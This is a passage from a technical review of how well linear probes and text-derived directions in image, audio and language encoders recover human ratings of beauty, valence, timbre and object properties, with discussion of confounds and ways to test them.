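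For yaw, by contrast, the small neural network beats the linear probe by 0.163, so the embeddings contain information about yaw that a weighted sum misses. Fine-tuning adds a further 0.370. The pictures clearly show which way the head is turned, and the encoders can be trained to capture it, but their usual training either leaves much of that information out of the embedding or encodes it in a form that even the small network can't extract. Fine-tuning also recovers a good deal of information about image quality that both the linear probe and the small network miss.

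The last two columns are the best scores Sonthalia and colleagues reached, although they call them upper bounds. On two sets of crowd photographs, fine-tuning did worse than the linear probe (0.689 against 0.734, and 0.840 against 0.869), and they acknowledge that better fine-tuning may exist. The fine-tuned scores also don't show how much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between raters, so AVA's 0.693 could be close to the limit set by that disagreement or well below it.

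The averages hide large differences between encoders.

| Encoder | Aesthetics (AVA) | Quality (KonIQ-10k) | Pitch (nodding) | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, image-only | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.663 | 0.624 |
| ResNet50, CLIP | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.120 |
| ViT-B/32, image-only | 0.609 | 0.713 | 0.673 | 0.305 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 0.710 | 0.790 | 0.920 | 0.360 |
| ConvNeXt, image-only | 0.644 | 0.744 | 0.909 | 0.384 |
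| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 0.750 | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.440 |
| DINOv2 | 0.566 | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.804 |

Of the seven encoders, DINOv2 scores lowest for aesthetics and quality and highest for yaw. It also scores highest for sideways tilt, at 0.512, while no version of CLIP exceeds 0.09. So no single encoder is best for linear readouts of every property. CLIP is a good starting point for sorting photographs by appeal, and DINOv2 is worth trying for detecting which way people are facing.

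CLIP's pattern may arise because captions rarely distinguish left from right. Mirroring a photograph reverses yaw and sideways tilt but not pitch, and most captions fit the mirror image equally well. Training on captions would then do little to help CLIP distinguish a photograph from its mirror image. This is a guess, and Sonthalia and colleagues' hypothesis about variety in the training data could also be right.

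### What people say about objects

Beauty and valence are overall judgements of a picture, but Braunstein and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's activations to predict ratings of specific attributes, such as whether an object is lightweight, shiny or lovable. Each rating is the median of at least three people's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. People rated words rather than pictures, and the model also received only a word, such as "bear".

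Stable Diffusion passes the word through CLIP's text encoder. A denoising network then starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps to produce a compressed version of an image, using CLIP's output at every step. Braunstein and colleagues generated 50 images per word and fitted ridge probes to three kinds of activation: the layers of the text encoder, the narrow middle of the denoising network (its *bottleneck*), and that network's output. They used nested cross-validation and kept all images of a word in the same fold.

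The average error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP's text encoder. It was higher at the bottleneck, where it hardly changed over the 50 denoising steps. It was highest at the output, where it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the human-like information about objects and that the denoising process only turns it into a picture.

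The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since probes predict the ratings best from CLIP's text output, which is computed before any image exists. The second half is less certain because the image generator's output is a spatial map, and a bear may appear in a different place in each of the 50 images. A linear probe gives each position its own weights, so it works poorly when an object's position varies. The information may therefore still be in the image even if it is harder to read linearly.

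They also found lower errors for non-spatial attributes, such as "do you love it?", than for attributes of shape, size, colour or material. They had expected the reverse from a model that generates images. Attributes of living things, such as having paws, had low errors as well. But these errors are hard to compare across attributes, because they are in rating points and some attributes vary much less than others. If nearly every object scores 1 for "does it have feathers?", a probe that always predicts 1 will have a small error. Always guessing the mean of an attribute with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5, while a probe that explains 75% of the variance in an attribute with a standard deviation of 1.5 has a larger error, 0.75. The comparison between stages avoids this problem because it uses the same attributes at each stage.

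Probes for "is it dense?" did not reliably beat chance on CLIP's output, although the ratings were fairly evenly spread. Braunstein and colleagues suggest this is because density depends on the ratio of weight to size, which captions seldom mention.

### Dimensions derived from similarity judgements

All these studies begin with a property that the researchers chose, but properties can also be inferred from people's choices. In the THINGS project, 12,340 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, giving 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. Researchers then fitted a model that gives each object a non-negative score on each of 66 dimensions, so that objects with similar scores tend to be chosen as belonging together. The dimensions were easy to name, with labels such as "animal-related", "red" and "round". The scores come entirely from human behaviour, although nobody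 rated the objects on these dimensions directly.

The original scores covered one picture per object, so a red apple and a green apple would have had the same score for redness. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) used CLIP to score each picture separately. They fitted a ridge regression to predict each dimension from the image encoder's final-layer activations for the 1,854 original pictures, then used the regressions to score all 26,107 pictures in the collection.

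Contier and colleagues wanted the scores for a brain-imaging study in which three people viewed 8,740 of the pictures. For all 66 dimensions, the scores predicted for individual pictures explained the brain responses better than a single score per object did. This is indirect evidence for the readout, but it comes from data that were not used to fit it.

*What is memorable across the Pacific Ocean shows evidence of prior learning* directly tests how well CLIP's second-to-last layer predicts an earlier set of 49 dimensions derived in the same way. It fits linear regressions to the same 1,854 objects. Predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.9 for 13 dimensions, above 0.8 for 33 and above 0.7 for 46. These correlations may be slightly too high because the study tuned each regression to maximise its fit, but they still suggest that a linear readout recovers most of what people use to tell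 everyday objects apart.

Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity*, predicted the 49 dimensions from 53 networks and used the predictions to calculate how similar people would find each pair of objects. The best networks were all versions of CLIP, with a correlation of up to 0.888. On pictures of a single kind of thing, such as only animals or only furniture, the correlation never exceeded 0.541. The readouts therefore capture differences between kinds of objects much better than differences within one kind. This may be partly because the dimensions were derived from judgements that compared objects of all kinds and seldom three animals or three pieces of furniture.

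A probe for beauty could have the same weakness. If it learns mainly that sunsets score higher than car parks, it will predict ratings well across a varied set of photographs but poorly within a set of sunsets.

### Timbre

Several models map audio recordings and text into one space, as CLIP does with images and text. Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, compared four of these models with human ratings of *timbre*, the quality that makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note. Thirty-four musically trained listeners heard short clips of 37 Chinese and 24 Western instruments and rated each clip on a nine-point scale for 16 words, such as "bright", "dark" and "raspy".

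Deng and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each clip's embedding and each word's embedding, without fitting a probe, then correlated these similarities with the mean ratings over the 61 instruments.

| Model | Mean correlation over 16 words | Words with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.117 | 12 |
| MS-CLAP | 0.027 | 7 |
| OpenFLAM | 0.021 | 7 |
| MuQ-MuLan | −0.011 | 7 |

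Two unrelated lists of values for 61 instruments typically correlate at about 0.13, positive or negative, by chance. There is therefore no sign that three of these models track the ratings, and only weak evidence that LAION-CLAP does. No noise ceiling is reported for these scores, but disagreement between listeners is unlikely to explain averages so close to zero.

A linear probe might still work. The text readout requires both that the model represents the brightness of a sound and that the text embedding of "bright" points in the matching direction. A poor match in direction can lower the score considerably. For the aesthetics of photographs in AVA, the best text prompts that Sonthalia and colleagues tried reached 0.410, compared with 0.720 for a direction fitted to ratings. A ridge probe on the same sound clips would distinguish between these two problems, although 61 instruments is a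 small sample for fitting one.

Deng and colleagues' second experiment had better results. They used a dataset in which ordinary people had linked words to settings of two audio effects, equalisation (which boosts or cuts parts of the frequency range) and reverberation. They applied the settings for each word to three music recordings at five strengths and checked whether a stronger effect moved the recording's embedding closer to the word's. It did in 78% of cases for MuQ-MuLan, about 72% for LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP, and 52.5% for OpenFLAM, which is close to chance.

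The model that did worst on instruments did best on effects. One difference between the experiments is that the second compares each recording with an altered copy of itself, which keeps the instrument and performance fixed. Clips of different instruments differ in many ways unrelated to brightness, and these can obscure a small difference in timbre. Reverberation also gave clearer results than equalisation in most models, and the most reliable words included "haunting", "church" and "echo". However, the test used only the matching word for each setting, so a recording that reverberation moved closer to every word in the list would still count as a success.

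Other evidence suggests that these models contain more information about timbre than the comparison with words recovers. In *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025) collected 2,614 ratings of how similar two sounds are, covering 334 sounds from 21 older datasets. Most of these datasets hold pitch constant, and listeners usually heard the sounds at equal loudness, so the ratings should mostly reflect timbre. Tian et al. compared the ratings with the distances between sounds in each of 18 representations.

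The two best sources of representations were CLAP, the type of model that includes LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP, and a network that Tian and colleagues had trained to infer a synthesiser's settings from its sound. For CLAP, the successful representation was a *style embedding* rather than the usual output embedding. A style embedding summarises the activations in several layers, for example by each channel's mean and standard deviation. Timbre may therefore be easier to recover from CLAP's hidden activations than from its output. However, similarity ratings don't show whether any single direction corresponds to "bright" or "warm", and neither study fitted a linear probe to ratings for such words.

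### Which properties and training methods give stronger readouts?

Average ratings of beauty, valence and arousal are all easy to predict from a good image encoder when the photographs are varied. Which of these properties is easier to predict differs between studies. Conwell and colleagues' object-recognition networks predicted arousal slightly better than valence, but CLIP predicted valence better than arousal in Yonekura and colleagues' survey of built spaces. The two studies used different pictures, raters and encoders, any of which could explain the reversal.

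Comparisons that change one thing at a time give the best evidence about training methods. Conwell and colleagues compared 24 copies of ResNet50, all trained on the same 4.5 million pictures of indoor scenes but for different tasks, such as detecting edges, estimating depth or naming objects. The two copies trained to recognise objects and scenes gave the best predictions for all four sets of ratings, so the training task matters even when the architecture and pictures are the same.

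The training pictures also matter, since all 24 copies did substantially worse than ResNet50 networks trained on more varied pictures. Adding more pictures of a similar kind may help less. A Swin Transformer explained 65% of the explainable variance when trained on a standard set of about 1.2 million pictures, and 67% when trained on the larger version of that set. A network trained without labels on a billion pictures reached 69%, no better than the ConvNeXt trained on 14 million labelled pictures.

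Captions appear to help, but it is hard to say how much. CLIP beat the best image-only network in the survey, a ConvNeXt, by 14 percentage points, but OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, far more than the ConvNeXt had. For a fairer test, Conwell and colleagues used nine encoders that Facebook had trained on the same set of about 15 million pictures. The encoders came in three sizes, each with one version trained on pictures alone, one trained on captions with CLIP's method, and one, called SLIP, that combined the two methods.

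With the pictures and architecture fixed, caption training alone beat image-only training by 4.1 points in the small encoder and 4.6 in the large one, with no clear difference in the middle one. Combining the two methods (SLIP) did better than either alone at every size. In the large encoder, the combination beat caption training alone by 12.1 points, a larger gain than that from replacing image-only training with caption training. OpenAI's large CLIP beat the large SLIP encoder by another 12.1 points, which Conwell and colleagues attribute at least partly to its training pictures. Both 12.1-point gaps have the same interval in the paper, so one of them may be a copying error.

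Sonthalia and colleagues' results are consistent with this but can't settle the question. On AVA, CLIP beats the image-only version of the same architecture by 0.10 to 0.11 in all three pairs, but the two models in each pair were trained on different images. The same problem affects Yonekura and colleagues' comparison and CLIP's strong results in Kaniuth and colleagues' test.

Even an unconfounded advantage for encoders trained on captions would have two possible explanations. Training on captions might teach an encoder more abstract distinctions that suit human judgements, or the captions might already contain those judgements. People who post a photograph of a sunset often call it beautiful, so an encoder trained to match pictures with such captions is partly trained on ratings of beauty. Conwell and colleagues raise this second possibility and do not treat CLIP's lead as proof that language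 is needed. The second explanation would also fit the failure of the probes for density, which few captions mention.

The effect of model size is even harder to isolate, because larger encoders often also differ from smaller ones in architecture, picture resolution or training data. The best CLIP encoder in both surveys was a large one. In the Facebook encoders, where the pictures were the same at every size, the benefit of captions did not grow steadily with size.

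An experiment could separate these causes by training encoders of several sizes on one large set of pictures, once without captions, once with the original captions, and once with captions stripped of words such as "beautiful" or "creepy". If the stripped captions helped as much as the originals, the benefit would have to come from something other than the judgements those words express.

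## Does the direction track the property or something correlated with it?

A probe can predict ratings well by detecting something that is only correlated with the rated property. Suppose a collection contains 500 landscapes with a mean valence of 5.5 and 500 city streets with a mean of 3.5, and the ratings within each scene type have a standard deviation of 0.75. A direction that only separates landscapes from streets then correlates with valence at 0.80 and accounts for 64% of the variance in the ratings, even though it can't tell a pleasant landscape from an unpleasant one. Scene type is a *confound* here, a second property that varies with the rated one and could explain the probe's success.

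Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection can't show whether a direction tracks valence or only detects landscapes. In a held-out set of 200, the landscapes are also more pleasant than the streets, so a landscape detector's correlation with valence is again about 0.80. A larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of that correlation. A permutation test doesn't help either, because shuffling the ratings also breaks their link with landscapes. The correlation changes only when the mix of photographs changes. Among landscapes alone, the detector gives every photograph about the same score, so it can't rank them by valence. In a collection of derelict farmland and handsome streets, with the average ratings of landscapes and streets swapped, its correlation with valence would be −0.80.

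The type of picture can predict ratings of paintings well. Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, used LAPIS, a set of 11,723 artworks with aesthetic scores and labels for 26 styles and 7 genres. For each label, they fitted a direction in CLIP embedding space that separates paintings with that label from the rest. The projections onto these 33 directions alone predicted the aesthetic scores with a rank correlation of 0.805. Adding a linear predictor that used the whole embedding raised this only to 0.817. Flower paintings had the highest weight and minimalism the lowest. A beauty probe could therefore do well on LAPIS largely by recognising styles and genres. But the labels alone might not reach 0.805, because the projections can also vary among paintings with the same label.

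Liu and Wagemans then fitted new weights for the same 33 directions on BAID, a set of artworks scored by votes in online contests. The correlation was only 0.380. Abstract Expressionism had the highest weight, although the abstract genre had been among the lowest on LAPIS. Contest votes partly reflect how well a work fits the theme, so the scores in the two sets don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, a direction fitted to the preferences in one collection may rank pictures wrongly in another.

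### Testing a direction on another dataset

One way to look for confounds is to fit a direction on one dataset and test it, unchanged, on another. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for their age, crowd and aesthetics datasets. The table gives the rank correlation of each transferred direction, the correlation of a direction fitted to the test dataset itself, and the cosine similarity between the two directions.

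| Fitted to | Tested on | Transferred direction | Test dataset's own direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics, AVA | Quality, KonIQ-10k | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Quality, KonIQ-10k | Aesthetics, AVA | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Aesthetics, AVA | Crowd counts, ShanghaiTech-B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Aesthetics, AVA | Crowd counts, ShanghaiTech-A | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Age, UTKFace | Quality, KonIQ-10k | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

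The paper doesn't name the encoder used for these figures. It is probably CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, because the directions' scores on their own datasets most closely match that encoder's.

The AVA direction correlates with the KonIQ-10k ratings at 0.45, while none of the age or crowd directions exceeds 0.08 in absolute value, so the AVA direction carries some information about those ratings. This is evidence that the direction captures more than a peculiarity of AVA, but it doesn't rule out a confound that both datasets share. For example, if people rate sharp photographs higher in both, a direction that only detects sharpness will transfer.

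Poor transfer is also hard to interpret, partly because KonIQ-10k is mainly about image quality and partly because the amount of data used for fitting matters. A crowd direction fitted to 1,201 pictures from another dataset ranked ShanghaiTech-A's pictures better than one fitted to 300 pictures from ShanghaiTech-A itself (0.82 against 0.75). AVA has almost 30 times as many rated photographs for fitting as KonIQ-10k, which may partly explain why transfer from AVA to KonIQ-10k works better than the reverse.

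The AVA direction ranks the crowds in ShanghaiTech-B by size slightly better than it ranks the images in KonIQ-10k by rating, although nobody fitted it to count people. It doesn't track crowd size in general, since it scores 0.00 on ShanghaiTech-A and 0.22 on a third crowd dataset. ShanghaiTech-B shows streets in Shanghai, where something the direction responds to probably varies with the number of people. The busier streets may be brighter or more colourful, for example. A correlation of almost 0.5 on a new dataset therefore doesn't by itself show that a direction measures the property it is named after.

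### What the cosine between two directions shows

The cosine compares the weights of two directions, while transfer also depends on the pictures. For directions u and v and a dataset whose embeddings have covariance table Σ, the correlation between the two sets of projection scores is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The correlation between embeddings' scores on two directions equals the cosine between the directions only if the embeddings vary equally along every dimension and the dimensions are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, but if the two dimensions correlate at 0.8 across a set of photographs, the scores will too. The directions (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) have a cosine of about 0.83, but their scores have a correlation of −1 in a dataset where only the second dimension varies.

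The table shows both kinds of mismatch. The AVA and ShanghaiTech-B directions are almost perpendicular, yet one of them ranks the other dataset's pictures fairly well. The UTKFace age direction has a cosine of 0.22 with the KonIQ-10k direction but barely ranks the KonIQ-10k pictures.

The cosine of 0.29 between the AVA and KonIQ-10k directions is larger than chance would make it, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. But it is near the bottom of the range for the other pairs of datasets with the same kind of label (0.26 to 0.54), and not far above the highest cosine between different kinds (0.22). Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between directions for the same property, as it did for the concept vectors built from matched stories. Fitting two directions to separate halves of AVA would show how high the cosine could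 be when the property, the raters and the kind of picture are all the same.

### What word associations already explain

Another check is whether a much simpler representation predicts the ratings equally well. Barenholtz (2026) did this for text in *World Properties without World Models*. Earlier claims that large language models represent places, dates, pain and emotions rested mainly on linear readouts of their activations. Barenholtz repeated the analyses with *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. The vector for a name or sentence was the average of its words' vectors, so word order had no effect.

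| Target | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.87 (Llama-2 7B) |
| Year a historical figure died | R² | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.78 (Llama-2 7B) |
| Pain against matched control sentences | Chance of ranking a pain sentence higher | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 (25 models) |

The emotion test shows that the simple vectors do so well because they capture words associated with a property, not just its name. A language model wrote stories about characters who feel one of twelve emotions, under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Averaged word vectors still identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about grief can mention funerals and tears without using the word "grief", so avoiding the name of a property is a weak control.

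The language models did better, but much of their advantage on places and dates came from identifying the right country or century. Some also came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. When Barenholtz used static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries instead of for words, R² for year of death was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same people. R² for coordinates was 0.79 with the entry vectors and about 0.90 with Llama-2.

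Barenholtz concludes that we would expect accurate readouts on held-out items whether or not language models have richer knowledge of the world. To support the claim that they do, researchers need tests in which word associations would lead to a different answer, such as a text that places an event somewhere its vocabulary doesn't suggest. They can also hold out whole groups. When each continent was held out in turn, every representation predicted the coordinates worse than the mean of the held-out places would. When periods of history were held out, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 while all the static vectors were below zero, which suggests that Llama-2 had learned something about dates that the static vectors lack.

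A similar baseline for photographs could average the word vectors for the objects in each picture, such as "beach", "palm tree" and "sunset". If this average predicts valence nearly as well as a CLIP embedding does, the probe may need little more than object recognition.

### Comparing a probe with probes for other concepts

A direction named "beauty" should correlate more strongly with beauty than with valence, brightness or sharpness. Testing this requires scores for those other properties as well.

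Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, made such a comparison for text, although they were testing language models' self-ratings rather than the probes. They built probes for four concepts (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight language models. In 100 conversations with each model, they asked it to rate itself on each concept from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They then compared each rating with all four probe scores, read from the activation just before the model's answer.

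A concept's rating was most strongly associated with that concept's own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, compared with 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. The strength of the associations favoured the matching probe somewhat more than in a control with shuffled concept names. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations per standard deviation of the interest probe, but by only 0.10 per standard deviation of the wellbeing probe. Testing the wellbeing rating against the wellbeing probe alone would have shown a positive association but missed the much stronger one with the interest probe.

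Similarity between two probes explains little of the association between one concept's rating and the other's probe. The cosine between the probes accounted for about 3% of the variation in the strength of that association, and the correlation between their scores for about 11%. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the ratings are unspecific. They defend the probes with two further tests, in which steering along a probe made responses express its concept more, and responses written to express the concept scored higher on the probe. Both tests compare high and low levels of one concept at a time, so a probe labeled "interest" might pass them even if it tracked general enthusiasm.

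The comparison group can also make a direction look more specific than it is. Barenholtz describes a "pain direction" that other researchers computed in language models by subtracting the average of control sentences from the average of sentences about pain. The controls included sentences about fear, so the subtraction removed much of what pain and fear share, and the pain direction's cosine with a fear direction was only 0.12. When the researchers used neutral sentences as controls instead, the cosine rose to 0.58.

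The same people or similar groups can rate one set of photographs for several properties, but we have to allow for the correlation between the ratings. Suppose beauty and valence ratings correlate at 0.7, and a beauty direction correlates with beauty at 0.8. If the direction's errors are uncorrelated with valence, its scores should correlate with valence at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A correlation of 0.56 is no cause for concern, but one of 0.75 would suggest that the direction also tracks pleasantness unrelated to beauty.

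### Holding the confound fixed

The simplest way to control for image category is to test within one category. If a valence direction ranks landscapes correctly against other landscapes, it must track more than whether an image is a landscape. Conwell and colleagues' probes predicted beauty well even among faces alone, so differences between categories can't fully explain their results.

Even a good probe's scores are usually lower within a category than over the whole collection, because the ratings vary less. In the example of landscapes and streets, suppose a probe is equally accurate everywhere, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Its R² is 0.77 over the whole collection but 0.36 among landscapes. Confounds can also exist within a category. For example, the pleasant landscapes may mostly be sunny.

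Before fitting the probe, researchers can balance the categories by selecting photographs so that landscapes and streets have the same average valence. Detecting landscapes then doesn't help predict valence. Balancing can require discarding much of the collection, since unpleasant landscapes may be rare. It can also create a new confound. If most of the unpleasant landscapes are burnt forests and rubbish tips, the probe can learn to detect ash and litter.

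Matched pairs control for more properties at once. Each pair contains two photographs that are alike in scene, season and brightness but differ in rating, and the probe is a direction fitted to the differences between their embeddings. Taking the difference largely cancels what the two photographs share, as with the matched stories. But researchers can only match photographs on properties they have thought of and measured, and each added property leaves fewer pairs.

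Editing a photograph gives a closer match, because everything outside the edit stays the same. But adding trees to a street changes its colours and shadows as well as its greenery. The encoder may also respond to traces left by the editing software. To control for this, researchers can edit the original photograph with the same software in a way that shouldn't affect the rating.

### Taking the confound out

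Researchers can also keep all the photographs and remove the confound statistically. For example, they can predict the ratings from measured covariates, such as brightness and scene type, and fit the probe to what is left over. The regression has to use only the photographs used to fit the probe. If a covariate is measured with error, part of the confound remains. Suppose raters judge how open each scene looks, and their average ratings have a reliability of 0.8. Regressing out those averages leaves 20% of the variance in openness itself, which the probe can still use.

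Researchers can instead regress the correlated property out of the activations. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of a place's country could predict. The original probe had predicted latitude with an R² of 0.88, but a new probe trained on what remained reached only 0.01, so nearly all the original success depended on information about countries. Yet the new probe ordered places within their countries better, with a correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.35. The original probe had probably been fitted mainly to separate countries, because most of the variance in latitude is between them. Likewise, a valence probe fitted to a mixed collection could rank landscapes poorly even if their embeddings contain the information needed to rank them well.

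A simpler version removes a single *nuisance direction*. Let n be a direction of length 1 that detects landscapes. We replace each embedding x with

x′ = x − (x·n)n

All the new embeddings have a projection score of zero on n, but other directions may still separate landscapes from streets. The researcher should therefore fit another landscape classifier to the new embeddings and check that it can't tell the two apart. If it can, researchers usually remove its direction too and repeat the check.

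This can remove part of the property too. Let p be the direction for pleasantness, and suppose

p = 0.8n + 0.6m

where m is perpendicular to n and separates pleasant from unpleasant photographs of the same type. Removing n leaves only 0.6m. If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, 64% of the variance in the pleasantness scores is gone.

Whether that is a loss depends on why landscapes had higher ratings. Perhaps the photographers took their landscapes in sunshine and their streets in the rain, and people would like both equally in the same weather. In that case, the 64% was an accident of the collection, and losing it is an improvement. Or perhaps people find open, green views pleasant in any weather. Then being a landscape is part of what makes a photograph pleasant, and the corrected direction no longer measures pleasantness as people judge it. Barenholtz's example has the same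 problem, because a place's country is part of where it is, and a readout of latitude that ignores countries misses most of the variation in latitude.

If nobody recorded the weather, these two explanations can produce exactly the same ratings and embeddings, so no statistical adjustment can distinguish between them. Testing them requires changing the photographs and asking people to rate them again.

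### Changing the pictures and testing people again

*GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of this approach. It used BigGAN, a network that generates a realistic picture from a list of random numbers z and a category such as "cheeseburger", and a second network that predicted how memorable each picture would be. The method learned a direction θ such that replacing z with z + αθ changed the predicted memorability by about α. The category stayed fixed, so the method couldn't make a picture more memorable by turning a cheeseburger into a person.

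They generated 1,500 sets of five pictures, with α running from −0.2 to 0.2 in each set. To test memory, they showed participants a stream of pictures, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked them to press a key when one repeated. Participants recognised more repeats with each increase in α, and the odds of recognising a picture roughly doubled from the lowest α to the highest. In a separate test, people found the pictures equally easy to tell from real photographs at every α, so a change in realism is unlikely to explain the effect.

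This is much stronger evidence than a correlation on held-out pictures, because moving along the direction changed how people performed. But it doesn't identify the cause, because as α rose, the main object became larger and more central, and the picture brighter and more colourful. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore learned another direction that changed only the predicted size of the object. Enlarging the object also improved memory, but by their estimates the odds of recognition rose by only about a fifth over the whole range, so size seems to be one cause among several. The pictures also helped to find possible confounds such as object size, which earlier research on memorability had overlooked.

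The same method could test a beauty probe. A researcher would find changes to z that raise the probe's score, then ask new raters how beautiful, bright, sharp and pleasant the resulting pictures are. If the beauty ratings don't rise too, the direction tracks something else. If they do, the changes affect beauty as people judge it, and the other ratings help show what else changed.

Goetschalckx and colleagues learned directions for aesthetics and emotional valence. The valence direction often made pictures more colourful and the skies in landscapes bluer. But only neural networks scored these pictures for beauty or valence. The one test with people measured how well they remembered the pictures, which improved slightly as the predicted aesthetic score rose. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would have found the pictures more beautiful or more pleasant.

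## Do text, images and sound give the same direction?

A dual encoder places text and images in one space, so we can make a direction for beauty without any rated photographs. We embed two opposed descriptions, such as "a beautiful picture" and "an ugly picture", subtract the second vector from the first, and project photographs onto the result to score them. So far, these scores have ranked photographs clearly worse than a fitted probe does, although they should do about as well if text and images share a direction for beauty.

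### Directions made from words

Write t₊ and t₋ for the embeddings of the two descriptions. The direction is

d = (t₊ − t₋) / ‖t₊ − t₋‖

and a photograph with embedding e gets the score e·d. This is the difference of means with a single sentence in each group.

The method comes from research on static word vectors, which found that differences between the vectors encode relations between words. Grand and colleagues (2022) used such differences to measure properties that vary by degree, a method called *semantic projection*. For example, subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a size direction, and projecting the vectors for animal names onto it should order the animals roughly from mouse to elephant. Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) apply semantic projection to images in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* They point out that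 this also assumes that text and image embeddings move in roughly parallel directions for the same concept.

### The modality gap

The *modality gap* is the separation between images and captions in a dual encoder's embedding space. If this gap is a constant offset, subtracting one description's embedding from another's cancels it, so the gap doesn't prevent us from using the resulting text direction on images.

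To see why, split each embedding into a shared part and an individual part. Let g be the average of all text embeddings and c what is particular to one description, so the description's embedding is g + c. Let h be the average of all image embeddings and x what is particular to one photograph, so its embedding is h + x. With a single description, the photograph's score is

(g + c)·(h + x) = g·h + c·h + g·x + c·x

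The first two terms are the same for every photograph, so they don't affect the order. The last term is the one we want. The third, g·x, differs between photographs but has nothing to do with beauty, because it only measures how far each photograph leans towards text in general. Subtracting the opposite description removes it:

(c₊ − c₋)·(h + x) = (c₊ − c₋)·h + (c₊ − c₋)·x

The first term on the right is again the same for every photograph.

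In a three-dimensional example, let the embedding of "beautiful" be (1, 4, 0) and that of "ugly" be (−1, 4, 0). Every text embedding has a 4 in the second position, and every photograph embedding has a 5 in the third.

| Photograph | Embedding | Dot product with "beautiful" | Dot product with the difference, (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 5) | 6 | 4 |
| B | (1, 2, 5) | 9 | 2 |
| C | (0, 3, 5) | 12 | 0 |

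The first number in each embedding is the photograph's beauty, so the correct order is A, B, C. Ranking the photographs by the single description gives C, B, A, while ranking them by the difference gives the correct order.

Subtracting one description's embedding from the other's removes only what the two descriptions share. The resulting vector may still point in a different direction from the one that separates beautiful photographs from ugly ones.

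### Text directions and fitted directions for photographs

Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022) made an early comparison in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, using AVA with 25,551 photographs held out for testing. They tried every pairing of 27 positive and 12 negative adjectives in the phrase "a [word] picture". The pair that best ranked the photographs used for fitting was "outstanding" and "horrible". They then added the names of 1,000 kinds of object to the phrase, one at a time, and compared each photograph with the average of the 1,000 positive embeddings and the average of the 1,000 negative ones.

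| Method | Rank correlation on AVA |
|---|---|
| One pair of phrases, CLIP | 0.435 |
| Phrases averaged over 1,000 subjects, CLIP | 0.539 |
| Linear probe, object-recognition encoder | 0.574 |
| Linear probe, CLIP | 0.683 |

Averaging probably helps because the peculiarities of each phrase cancel out. With averaging, the text direction performs almost as well as a probe fitted to 230,000 ratings on a similarly sized encoder trained to recognise objects. A probe fitted on CLIP itself still performs much better, so the text direction misses much of what a weighted sum of CLIP's features can recover.

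The text direction also depended on ratings, because Hentschel and colleagues chose the adjectives by their performance on AVA's fitting set. Someone without ratings would have to guess which of the 324 pairs worked best.

They also checked whether CLIP's advantage came only from its 400 million training pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on about 14 million labelled pictures scored 0.554 with a linear probe. Two other ResNet-50s, trained on 12 and 15 million captioned pictures, scored 0.623 and 0.662. The number of pictures therefore can't explain the whole advantage, although the pictures also differed.

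Sonthalia and colleagues searched more widely for prompts, trying 500 single prompts and 100 opposed pairs written by a GPT model. The table shows the best rank correlation for each method. The regression figures are averages over the three versions of CLIP.

| Label | Best single prompt | Best opposed pair | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics, AVA | 0.367 | 0.410 | 0.720 |
| Image quality, KonIQ-10k | 0.103 | 0.547 | 0.817 |
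| Age, Adience | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.917 |
| Crowd size, UCF-QNRF | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.867 |

On KonIQ-10k, subtraction turns a nearly useless direction into a fairly good one. On AVA it helps only slightly, and for crowd size it makes the direction worse. One possible reason is that the smallest crowd in UCF-QNRF has 49 people, so a prompt for the low end, such as "an empty street", describes a kind of picture the set doesn't contain. The search also covered five times as many single prompts as pairs, which gave single prompts more chances to do well.

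### Ratings of food

In *Predicting individual food valuation via vision-language embedding model*, Kojima, Toyama and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between fitted weights and text. They asked 199 Japanese adults to rate 896 pictures of food from 1 to 8 on how much they liked the food, how tasty it was and how healthy it was. Participants answered one question on each of three days, after three hours without eating.

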